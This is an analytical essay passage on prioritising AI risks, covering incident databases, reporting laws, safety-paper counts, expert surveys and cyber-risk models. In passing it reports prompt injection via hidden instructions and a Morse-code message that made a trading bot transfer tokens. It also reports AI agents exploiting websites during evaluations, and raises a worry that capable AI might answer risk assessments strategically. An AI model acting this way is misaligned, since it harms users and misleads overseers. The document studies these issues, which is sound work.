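Databases also can't include what hasn't happened yet, and there is now some evidence about who anticipated later incidents. In January 2025, attacks on AI systems made up 1% of incidents, and cases of AI pursuing its own goals less than 1%. Atherton's list for mid-2026 includes a Brazilian court petition with hidden instructions meant to manipulate an AI tool, and a message in Morse code that got a trading bot to transfer $200,000 in tokens. In November 2026, the AI Incident Database recorded AI agents that tried to exploit a research organisation's website during a safety evaluation. The OECD's monitor described a "rogue" OpenAI agent that breached an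 Australian health department's website in June.

A few cases don't establish a rate, but they show that a funder who followed the January 2025 shares would have spent almost nothing on two problems that soon occurred.

A low count can even be the result of past research. Researchers found the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft's email assistant before any attacker was known to have used it. If security researchers always found flaws before attackers used them, attacks would make up 0% of harmful incidents. If a funder cut the researchers' budget for that reason, the percentage would soon rise.

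### One entry each

The shares don't reflect severity, because each entry counts as one incident. In one entry from Atherton's list, scammers used an AI-generated picture of a missing puppy to get money for vet's bills from a couple in Florida. In another entry in the database, from November, Taiwanese prosecutors accuse a ring of using voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people of at least US$28 million.

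The number of entries in an incident database can be far smaller than the number of cases they describe. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024, with one case each, and 12 for 2025, with an estimated total of between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Much of the 2025 total apparently comes from three entries that each describe many cases, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about its users.

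The number of entries therefore rose sixfold, while the estimated number of cases rose at least 5,000-fold. Neither figure measures how much more dangerous chatbots became. The estimate of cases depends heavily on what OpenAI published in one year but not the other.

### The missing denominator

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with companies' official filings and links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. This may be because OpenAI's products are unusually dangerous, or just because they have many users or attract many reporters.

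Mengesha and colleagues separate these explanations. The number of recorded incidents is roughly

exposure × harms per unit of exposure × share of harms recorded.

With invented figures, a chatbot's record over two years might look like this.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 million | 400 million |
| Harms per million conversations | 1 | 0.5 |
| Actual harms | 100 | 200 |
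| Share recorded | 20% | 20% |
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 40 |

Incidents double, although each conversation is half as dangerous as before. The count would also have gone from 20 to 40 if the chatbot and its use had stayed the same and journalists had reported 40% of the harms instead of 20%.

Although the rate fell, twice as many people were harmed in the second year. An engineer needs the rate to judge whether the safeguards improved, but a funder dividing money between problems needs the total harm, and by that measure the chatbot became a bigger problem. The incident count gives the right trend in total harm here only because the share of incidents recorded stayed the same.

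Mengesha and colleagues sort problems by whether exposure and the rate of harm per unit of exposure are rising or falling. A problem is "escalating" if both are rising, "mitigating" if exposure is rising but the rate is falling, as with the invented chatbot, "concentrating" if exposure is falling but the rate is rising, and "receding" if both are falling. Comparing two periods is easier than estimating a true rate, because a bias that stays the same cancels out. The method goes wrong if the bias changes, as it does when the press becomes more interested in AI.

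An analyst using it starts with a precise question, such as how many conversations with US users who seek support over suicidal thoughts go badly in a calendar year. The analyst then looks for direct measurements of harm and exposure, combines partial sources if there are none, and asks experts as a last resort. If the experts' plausible range is wider than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate. This rule is useful for a hazard list too, since a reader can learn more from "nobody can estimate this to within a factor of 100" than from a blank.

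Exposure is usually harder to measure than the number of incidents. For driverless cars, Abraham and colleagues could use miles driven in California, where companies have to report them. For deepfakes, they had to rely on the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They measured popularity by the stars users had given each project, with a star's value halving every two years. This might track interest among programmers, but it's a poor measure of how many fake videos people see. They concluded that statistical models couldn't determine the risk from data like these. They suggested that panels of experts use the models' output to judge what stage a problem has reached, for example whether it is still rare or has become routine.

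### How aviation uses voluntary reports

Aviation has had this limitation since 1976, when NASA started the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. People have a reason to report their own mistakes because the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly.

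NASA warns users of its incident database that the number of reports on a subject can't show how common the problem is. Reporting is voluntary, and some people are more likely to report than others. The counts are at best a minimum. NASA uses the reports to find out what can go wrong and why, and alerts the industry when one describes a danger that needs attention.

AI incident databases serve a similar purpose to voluntary aviation safety reports but draw on poorer sources. A pilot can report a near miss that no passenger noticed, while an AI incident is usually recorded only after it makes the news. Aviation safety analysts have also never had to rely on voluntary reports to calculate rates, because investigators look into every serious accident and airlines record flights and hours flown.

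### What mandatory reporting adds

Governments have begun to require reports of AI incidents, which should make incident databases less dependent on journalists. Mengesha and colleagues describe the main reporting requirements as of May 2026.

| Law | Who must report | What they report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Serious incidents, to national authorities |
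| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Providers | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of frontier developers | Similar to California |

At that time they found no other jurisdiction that required reports specifically about AI. Australia may introduce such a requirement. According to an AI-written summary in the OECD's monitor, its prime minister responded to the health department breach by announcing a regulator that would require rapid incident reports. The European rules are still changing. Golpayegani and colleagues note that amendments to the AI Act came into force in July 2026, when some of the Act's obligations did not yet apply.

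These laws will help most with the hazards that news stories cover worst. A company may know about a security breach or an agent that escaped its controls long before a reporter does. If a law requires every frontier developer to report such events, a year without reports is much stronger evidence that none occurred than a year without news stories, provided that the companies would notice an event and comply.

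The EU and American reporting laws will add little data on the domains where Rao and colleagues found the most incidents. The EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious, and the American laws leave out nearly everything short of a disaster. A voice-cloning scam, or a chatbot that slowly makes a teenager more isolated, will usually fall below the threshold. Researchers may not see the reports that do exist, because the European authorities have no duty to combine or publish them and the American laws don't require public disclosure.

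Even a complete set of incident reports would lack a denominator for calculating rates. The EU requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, and its code for general-purpose AI asks for something similar, but neither the requirement nor the code prescribes how to analyse the data. Companies already count conversations, tasks and users for their own purposes. If regulators asked for those figures on the same form as the incidents, they could calculate rates for the hazards that the law covers.

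## Where safety research effort goes

If unweighted lists lead researchers to work on the wrong problems, the effect should appear in what they publish. Several groups have counted AI safety papers by topic, mostly using language models to sort them. They found large gaps between topics, though the size of the gaps depends on what each group counted as safety. Overall, the papers are far from evenly divided among the entries on a list.

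### Counts by topic

The largest recent count, Silva's *Whose Safety?* (2026), covers 69,290 papers accepted from 2020 to 2025 by ten conferences on machine learning, language technology and AI ethics. A language model picked out the papers on safety and ethics from their titles and abstracts, and a second model coded those in more detail. The number of safety papers rose from 34 (0.5% of all papers) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. The table shows some of the 19 topics among the 2,182 safety papers.

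| Topic | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (working out how a model produces its outputs) | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training (training a model to behave as intended) | 398 | 18.2% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising work that people can't easily check) | 113 | 5.2% |
| Safety of several interacting AI agents | 19 | 0.9% |
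| Scheming and deception by models | 14 | 0.6% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11 | 0.5% |
| Control (limiting what an untrustworthy model can do) | 2 | 0.1% |
| Biological risk | 1 | Under 0.1% |

If the papers had been divided equally, each topic would have had about 5% of them. Scheming, dangerous capabilities, control and biological risk together have 28 papers, or 1.3%. Silva concludes that research on catastrophic risk is almost absent from these conferences.

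That conclusion is too strong, because most of the topics are methods, not hazards. A paper on interpretability may aim to detect scheming, but it counts only under interpretability. Safety researchers also publish much of their newest work as preprints and blog posts. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) therefore added preprints from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers to its collection.

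The ratio of safety to ethics papers also depends on how the two are defined. Silva found nearly twice as many ethics papers as safety papers over the six years. Roytburg and Miller searched an overlapping set of conferences for *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) and found almost as many safety papers (2,874) as ethics papers (2,959), plus 609 that mixed the two. Their safety category includes general work on robustness and explainability, which Silva left out.

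These labels matter most for discrimination. Silva's main concern is racial harm, and only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. This is partly because the sorting rules put most work on social bias under ethics, as Silva acknowledges. But a check that doesn't depend on the sorting gave a similar result. Of 254 papers about race in either field, 3 described the harm in the vocabulary of safety. In the two fields combined, fairness and discrimination is the largest group, with 1,778 of 6,408 papers, or 28%. A funder who counted only papers labelled "safety" would think hardly anybody studied discrimination. Misinformation has 187 papers, or 3%, although it made up 13% of recorded incidents in the comparison of model cards, catalogues and news reports.

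### Research on AI in use

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined how much researchers study AI products after release in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 generative AI papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They searched the titles and abstracts for words connected with areas they considered high-risk, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, invented facts and copyright. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched.

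Those percentages are shares of all generative AI papers, including those on making models more capable. Only 16% of the company papers and 12% of the university papers were about safety or reliability. The study's figures imply that roughly 114 of about 670 safety papers, or about one in six, dealt with the high-risk areas, after adjusting for authors from other institutions. The search would have missed any paper that didn't use its search terms.

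Some gaps are still striking. Strauss and colleagues found no papers on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, and only four on the filters and moderation systems that companies rely on every day. By 2025, families were already suing one chatbot company over teenagers who had formed romantic attachments to its bots and harmed themselves.

### "Concrete Problems" and real accidents

Complaints that safety research overlooks real failures predate these counts. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in 2016, listed five ways a machine-learning system could go wrong: harmful side effects, gaming its own reward, inadequate oversight, unsafe exploration while learning, and failure in unfamiliar conditions. The list gave no likelihoods. Roytburg and Miller credit it with defining a technical agenda for the field.

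In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the five problems with real cases. For unsafe exploration, they chose the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The software had failed to identify a pedestrian who was crossing outside a crosswalk, but accident investigators mainly blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". The car's human supervisor had been looking at a phone, and managers rarely checked for such behaviour, though they could have. In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the driver could have overridden Autopilot but had come to rely on it too much.

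The example chosen for inadequate oversight is a cancer adviser based on IBM's Watson, in which a Houston hospital invested $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented the system from using patient records, so it learned from guidelines and journal articles. It failed to adapt when a new drug changed the treatment of lung cancer, and when the project ended, no doctor had trusted it enough to use it on patients.

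Raji and Dobbe conclude that investigators rarely trace such failures to a technical fault alone. They picked a handful of cases to illustrate the list's definitions, so their paper doesn't show how often this is true. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* makes the same point from a much larger sample. In the 1,331 incidents involving children, most of the harm came from how people and organisations used a system, not from the model alone. Kong (2026) suggests in *Child Safety in Generative AI* that compilers may miss what goes wrong in practice because they often derive their categories from regulations or theory.

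Adding likelihoods to the list would not have identified these missing hazards. A funder could have known the exact probability of all five problems in 2016 and still not have considered that a safety driver might be distracted by a phone.

The list's influence on later research is also hard to see. Scalable oversight, one of the five problems, accounts for 5% of Silva's safety papers, while interpretability, which is not on the list, accounts for 35%.

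### How research agendas choose their topics

Research agendas are closer to funding decisions than hazard lists are, because they are written partly for funders. In April 2025, more than 100 researchers, company staff and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for technical AI safety research. The organisers had drafted *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) from earlier reports and agendas, then revised it to keep the points on which participants broadly agreed. They named the MIT repository as one of their 14 sources, so an unweighted list did contribute to a research agenda, though nobody can tell how much difference it made.

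The document defines risk assessment as understanding the severity and likelihood of harm, and it calls quantitative risk assessment an important open area of research. But it describes no step in which anyone estimated the likelihood of the hazards behind each topic. Participants chose topics by agreement, so a topic could be included because many of them were familiar with it.

A second meeting in May 2026 led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The document responds to events such as a growing number of misuse incidents and the spread of AI agents, and it adds society's ability to withstand failures as a separate area of research. It also calls the study of AI's effects on society "greatly under-emphasized". It doesn't rank topics by likelihood either, but it does cite some frequencies, including an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11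 countries had their images turned into sexual deepfakes in a single year.

The drafters consider the science on that hazard comparatively mature. They think the main obstacles are a lack of common standards, slow adoption, and safeguards that are too easy to remove. So even if the harm is common, much of the remaining work is for companies rather than researchers.

The *Expert Survey* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, is the only one of these three agendas with a numerical ranking. The institute invited 515 specialists, and 53 of them rated some of 105 research areas from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. For importance, they rated how strongly they agreed that solving an area's core problems would "significantly reduce the risk of severe harm", meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. For tractability, they rated how strongly they agreed that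 an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress.

The importance question includes likelihood only implicitly. Suppose research in one area would halve a 10% risk of a disaster, and research in another would halve a 0.01% risk of an equally bad one. An expert could strongly agree that both reductions are significant and give both areas a 5, even though the first would prevent 1,000 times as much expected harm.

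The scores also come from very few people. The top area, forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow, got its perfect score for importance from three respondents. If one of them had answered 3 instead of 5, the area would have fallen from first place to sixth.

Still, the experts' ranking is very different from the ranking by paper count. Six of their top ten areas concern better tests for dangerous capabilities, a topic with 11 papers in Silva's count. The categories don't match exactly, but a gap this large suggests that conference papers are a poor guide to what specialists think is worth funding.

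### Other explanations for the gaps

Lists are only one possible cause of these gaps, and several others have better evidence behind them.

Companies have commercial reasons to study some problems and avoid others. Strauss and colleagues' figures allow a rough test, because they compare companies with universities, which don't sell chatbots. Misinformation appeared in 1.5% of university papers but 0.5% of company papers, while invented facts and coding errors appeared in 0.8% of university papers and 1.6% of company papers. Companies therefore published relatively more about faults that annoy customers and less about harm to other people. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found a similar pattern in 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. None was about the safety of interacting AI agents, and companies' incentives are likely to stay weak in three neglected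 areas, according to the paper.

Universities don't fill the gap, perhaps because companies hold the records of how people use their products. In Silva's count, only 0.8% of safety papers and 4.8% of ethics papers drew on deployed systems. Outsiders can sometimes find other data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes an analysis of posts on a ChatGPT discussion forum, where talk of emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before the mainstream press reported it.

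Researchers may also choose problems they can turn into a paper quickly. About 94% of Silva's safety papers used automated metrics, while 1% studied people. An automated test can give a result in days, whereas a study of how a chatbot affects teenagers could take years. However, a shortage of good benchmarks doesn't always deter researchers. Fairness is the largest group in the combined count, even though Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes a lack of standardised data for tracking it over time.

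Colleagues and funders also influence what researchers work on. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one community, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 95% of their 3,555 papers as not engaging in any depth with the other field's concerns. Someone who trains in an interpretability group will probably write about interpretability, whatever the hazard lists contain. A lack of money can hold back even a popular priority. Of the 31 survey respondents who favoured work on anticipating dangerous capabilities, five said without being asked that the main obstacle was a lack of funding for talented people.

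Neglecting some areas of safety research may be sensible. The survey's respondents rated access control for AI systems 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, so a small funder could reasonably leave it to one with more money.

Many safety researchers deliberately work on rare but extreme harms. Strauss and colleagues blame this outlook, along with commercial pressure, for the neglect of everyday products. But a rare catastrophe can have a larger expected loss than a common nuisance, so a mismatch between research and incident records isn't necessarily a mistake. It would be one if researchers had greatly overestimated the catastrophe's probability, which can't be determined by counting papers.

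The counts also don't show that work on catastrophe has displaced work on present harms. Ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, and their share of all papers rose slightly, from 4.6% to 6.0%. This agrees with the survey experiments on headlines about extinction. However, ethics lost ground at the machine-learning and language conferences, and it might have grown faster without the boom in safety research.

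### What would show that lists are to blame

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether hazard lists change research funding. Silva states that companies' safety frameworks determine which evaluations people build, and that these evaluations shape what researchers can fund and publish. The paper doesn't test this, and its own count of conference papers fits the claim badly. The frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but the conferences accepted only a dozen papers on dangerous-capability tests and biological risk, perhaps because the companies do that work internally.

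The *Expert Survey* addresses the question more directly. It argues that funders who lack a ranking may favour the most visible laboratories and the prevailing approaches. That mistake fits the lopsided paper counts better than dividing money equally among the entries on a list, but the claim is untested.

A convincing test of whether hazard lists affect research funding would need a list that changed for reasons unrelated to the hazards. Compilers usually add an entry because evidence about that hazard is growing, and the same evidence attracts researchers, so a rise in funding after the list appears proves little about the list's effect. If a taxonomy instead split one category into three only for tidiness, and that category's combined share of grants then rose relative to unchanged categories, the new layout would be the likely cause.

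The test has to use each topic's share of safety papers, because the whole field is growing fast. Silva counted 160 safety papers in 2023 and 1,282 in 2025. A topic that went from 10 papers to 30 in that time would have tripled while its share fell from 6% to 2%.

Even a clear shift in shares of funding would show only that lists influence where money goes. To show misallocation, a researcher would also need estimates of likelihood, severity and tractability good enough to establish that the money would have prevented more harm elsewhere.

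Two cases could help test whether listing a topic affects how much research it gets. In 2025 the foundation Open Philanthropy invited proposals in 21 research areas, on which it planned to spend $40 million. A researcher could compare later work in those areas with work in similar areas that the foundation left out, though it presumably chose areas that already looked promising. The planned removal of misinformation from NIST's framework would be a better test, since the reason for it has nothing to do with how common misinformation is. But the US government also awards research grants and could cut them directly, which would make it hard to isolate the effect of the removal. The most useful evidence would therefore come from private funders and companies outside the United States that use the framework but don't depend on American grants.

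## Expert estimates and risk models

Showing that research money goes to the wrong hazards requires likelihoods, which neither incident records nor counts of papers provide. Experts can estimate a likelihood for every hazard on a list, including harms that have never happened, and in 2025 a large panel of experts did this for the MIT AI Risk Repository.

### Three rounds and 100 points

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists from 37 countries about the repository's 24 subdomains. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, then see the previous round's results with anonymous comments and can revise their own ratings. The first round was in September 2025, with two more in October and November. Of the 272 specialists, 214 completed all three rounds.

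For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely each level was over the next five years. The scale defined each level for ten kinds of harm, two of which appear below.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
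| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion |

The other eight included damage to privacy and democracy. MIT FutureTech, which ran the study, told experts to use the highest level that applied if a risk could cause several kinds of harm.

The experts did this twice, once for each of two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues kept both descriptions short, so two experts could have imagined quite different policies.

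Under business as usual, the average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. With mitigations, all 24 stayed above 5%, but only the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual stayed above 10%.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapon design | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
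| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics, or racing between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

### A nearly flat ranking

The mean severities are almost useless for setting priorities. The top five risks differ by only 0.05 on a five-point scale, and the typical one on the list scores around 3.

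Two risks can have the same average severity score but very different expected losses. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that the average is calculated by multiplying each level's number by its share of the points and adding the results. A risk with 80 points on "substantial" and 20 on "catastrophic" scores 3.4, and so does one with 60 on "substantial" and 40 on "severe". Suppose a substantial harm costs $10 million, a severe one $1 billion and a catastrophic one $100 billion. The expected loss is then about $20 billion for the first risk and $0.4 billion for the second, a fiftyfold difference.

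The chance of catastrophe is a better guide. It is 1.7 times as high for dangerous capabilities as for false information, although their mean severities are nearly equal. But the intervals for the top four hazards overlap heavily, so a different panel could easily rank them differently. The estimates for the whole list also fall in a narrow range, from just over 5% to 21.5%.

If those numbers are right, a funder loses little by ignoring them. In the earlier research budget model, with one unit of effort per risk and equal losses from each catastrophe, dividing the effort equally among these five risks leads to an expected loss less than 2% higher than the best allocation would. Saeri and colleagues wanted to help people prioritise, but their results, taken literally, support dividing money about equally among the risks.

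The question's format may have reduced the differences between the experts' estimates. People dividing 100 points among five levels tend to drift towards equal shares, which would put 20 on "catastrophic". If the experts gave the equal split a weight of 0.25, as the decision analysts did, one who thought catastrophe impossible would still put 5% on it. A reported 6% would correspond to a belief of 1.3%, and the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities to a belief of 22%. A less than fourfold difference in reported estimates could therefore reflect a more than sixteenfold difference in beliefs. It is unknown whether this happened, but MIT could test it by giving half of a future panel a scale with the top level split in two.

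The comparison is also less clear because different groups of experts rated different risks. Experts gave probabilities only for risks they knew about, so the number rating each risk ranged from 34 to 163. Environmental harm, which had the fewest specialists, was among the five risks given a probability above 10% even with mitigations. Its specialists may be right, or they may worry more about their own subject than other specialists do about theirs.

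Everyone chose up to three risks from the full list that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first with 26.8%, followed by concentration of power with 23.5%. Overreliance on AI ranked 8th on this question but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may find risks outside their field more striking, or may care about things that the severity scale misses. A funder deciding how to prioritize overreliance would find two very different rankings from the same panel.

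The difference between the two scenarios may be more useful than the estimates for either one, because funders pay to reduce risk. The experts estimated that mitigations would cut the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics by more than half, and from dangerous capabilities by a little less than half. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask directly about tractability, and they warn that the size of these reductions could reflect how tractable the experts thought each risk was, work already under way, or the fact that higher estimates had more room to fall.

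### Beliefs, forecasts and the 10% line

Saeri and colleagues describe the probabilities as summaries of expert belief, not "calibrated real-world frequencies". When estimates are calibrated, events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. The participants were specialists in AI risk without a record of accurate forecasts. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may also be unusually worried about it.

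The definition of catastrophe also makes experts more likely to give high answers. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion in the pilot version to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage every year. A harm costing $20 billion a year would still qualify if an expert added up the damage over the five years, but not if the expert pictured a single disaster. The scale also puts the permanent loss of democracy on the same level as a million deaths.

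Forecasting tournaments, in which participants estimate probabilities and try to persuade each other, have produced far lower numbers. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but a catastrophe there meant about 800 million deaths. These estimates are compatible with the Delphi panel's if each tenfold increase in the death toll makes an event between 4 and 14 times less likely, which isn't absurd. The tournament results therefore neither refute nor support the panel's estimates. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 about eight times higher than skilled forecasters did, so the choice of respondents can matter more than the differences between most of the 24 risks.

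Saeri and colleagues also report that their results broadly agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. This agreement gives some reassurance about the general level of the estimates, but it can't support their ranking, because all the ranked estimates fall within one order of magnitude of each other.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for the public, states that most established frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. This conclusion depends on the experts being about right about how large the probabilities are, which is what they were least able to check. If the true figure were 1%, many regulators would still want action, but they would need a different argument for it.

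A reader also cannot combine the 18 risks into an overall probability, because the categories overlap. An AI system that helped somebody make a biological weapon would belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so a single event could be counted several times. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but that calculation doesn't hold for overlapping categories. Saeri and colleagues point out that they never asked for the joint probability.

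The study also lacks a baseline. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a post announcing the results, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of AI alone. If they changed little, AI might be associated with these catastrophes without making them more likely. A survey with one number per risk can't settle this, but modeling each risk with and without AI could at least provide an estimate of the difference.

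### Building a risk model

A risk model replaces one large guess with several smaller ones. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this for AI, using cyberattacks as its main example.

They begin by choosing scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Their categories allow 560 combinations, which they reduce by looking at past attacks, removing implausible pairs (amateurs rarely attack well-guarded military systems) and keeping cases where AI might help in different ways. For each remaining scenario, they estimate how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success causes. They break down the chance of success by the steps an attacker has to complete.

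If an attacker needs every step to work, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of the steps, as the reactor analysts did. If either of two routes is enough, the analyst calculates the chance that both fail and subtracts it from 1. The example below uses invented figures for a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
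| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per group each year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance of getting in by a deceptive email | 10% | 15% |
| Chance of getting in through a software flaw | 6% | 8% |
| Chance of getting in by either route | 15.4% | 21.8% |
| Chance of then spreading through the network | 50% | 55% |
| Chance of then locking the files | 60% | 65% |
| Successful attacks a year | 46 | 140 |
| Damage per successful attack | $2 million | $2.2 million |
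| **Expected damage a year** | **$92 million** | **$309 million** |

No single estimate rises by more than half, but the expected damage more than triples because the increases multiply. Someone who is asked for one overall number could easily miss this.

The model also helps funders choose between research projects. With AI in use, halving the success rate of deceptive emails would reduce expected damage by about a third, since attackers could still use software flaws. Halving the chance that an attack spreads through the network would reduce expected damage by half. If both projects cost the same and were equally likely to work, the funder should choose the one that limits spreading. A funder could not make this comparison from a hazard list with the single entry "cyberattacks", even if that entry had a probability.

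To fill in the column without AI, analysts can use incident reports and the past frequency of attacks. Murray and colleagues tested whether an expert reviewer would notice bad figures by giving him twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This was a single test of one reviewer, and recognising an implausible figure is easier than producing an accurate one.

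The column with AI is harder to fill in because there are few records of what AI contributed to attacks. Murray and colleagues therefore ask experts to work from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing AI. They sort the tasks by difficulty and choose about five. For each task, an expert imagines an AI model that can reliably solve that task but nothing harder, and estimates how likely criminals with access to the model would be to complete a step of an attack. Analysts can then use a new model's benchmark score to find an estimate without reconvening the panel.

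Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. The experts discuss their answers, then each answers again. A computer draws a value for every input from one expert's ranges, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times across all the experts. This technique, called Monte Carlo simulation, gives a range of results instead of one figure, so an analyst can state the chance that yearly damage will exceed, say, $1 billion.

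### What nine cyber models found

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The AI systems available at the time increased the estimated risk for seven of them. The number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage all contributed, in proportions that varied by attack. Of 14 categories of attacker activity, AI helped most with gaining initial access, running malicious code and causing the final damage.

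Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI for one of the nine models. They disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't go above 100%. They also disagreed more about harder benchmark tasks, so the estimates were least certain for the more capable AI systems that people most want to know about. The cyber study advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. It gives them so that other experts can find the estimate they disagree with, which they can't do with a rating of "high".

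The expert time required limits how much of a hazard list could be modeled this way. One model can take up to a month of part-time work by experts who understand both AI and the subject. Nine models cover part of one of the 24 subdomains in the MIT repository, and nine for each subdomain would make 216. Murray and colleagues do not claim that the method works for bias or effects on jobs, where there may be no attacker and no clear sequence of events. A funder could use the value of information to choose which hazards to model.

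Jackson and colleagues, who reported on a 2026 workshop of 22 experts, also cover a broader method called probabilistic risk assessment for AI. Wisakanto and colleagues adapted it from nuclear risk assessment, and it gives bands instead of single probabilities. Assessors start from the system itself instead of choosing attacks in advance. They examine its capabilities, its knowledge of particular subjects, what it can access, and the parts of society it could affect. They ask how each could lead to harm, whether because the system is competent or because it isn't. They then trace the paths forwards from the system and backwards from the harm.

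The likelihood of harm from misuse is the chance that a capability exists, times the chance that somebody misuses it if it exists, times the chance that the misuse causes harm. With invented values of 50%, 10% and 2%, the result is 0.1%. Assessors report the likelihood band that contains this figure and combine it with a severity level in a matrix of ten risk levels. The method should miss fewer hazards than a handful of chosen scenarios would, though Murray and colleagues think it could generate an overwhelming number of scenarios. The bands are too wide to rank similar hazards, but they would separate a one in 100 risk from a one in a million risk.

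### Simulated experts

Since suitable experts are scarce, Murray and colleagues also had a language model play five experts, each with a detailed profile, such as a specialist who breaks into companies' systems to test their defences. The model first analysed what an AI system could do if it could solve a given benchmark task, then gave an estimate, checked it for over- and underconfidence, and explained it. The analysts averaged the five estimates.

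They tested these simulated experts in several ways:

- The language model could tell from descriptions which hacking tasks would take people longer.
- It gave higher estimates of the risk when the imagined AI system could solve harder tasks.
- Its estimates changed in sensible directions when the attacker became more skilled or the defences improved.
- When it used two benchmarks of similar abilities, the estimated effects of the same AI systems were within 3.6 percentage points of each other.
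- Its estimates followed the same trends as those of one of two groups of human experts.

These are reasonable checks for obvious nonsense, but none of them compares an estimate with what later happened. An estimator can give consistent answers that are still wrong. Close agreement with one human group also means less agreement with the other, and nobody knows which group was right.

In the cyber study, the simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of the human experts but lower estimates of quantities, which made their total risk estimate lower. The gap widened for more capable AI. The simulated experts were also more certain than the humans, which is a reason to trust them less. All five were profiles of one language model with the same training, so they may all make the same mistake, which averaging would not remove. A human expert checked all the model's estimates of AI's effect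 for implausible values, but this could miss errors that looked reasonable.

Workshop participants were also concerned that AI systems would be estimating the dangers of AI. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable systems might recognise when they are taking part in a risk assessment and answer strategically. They favour combining simulated experts with human ones and testing them separately for each subject. Skilled forecasters might also substitute for scarce specialists, but the workshop did not settle whether they could judge, for instance, how much a language model helps with one technical step of an attack.

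### Errors that multiply, and paths nobody modelled

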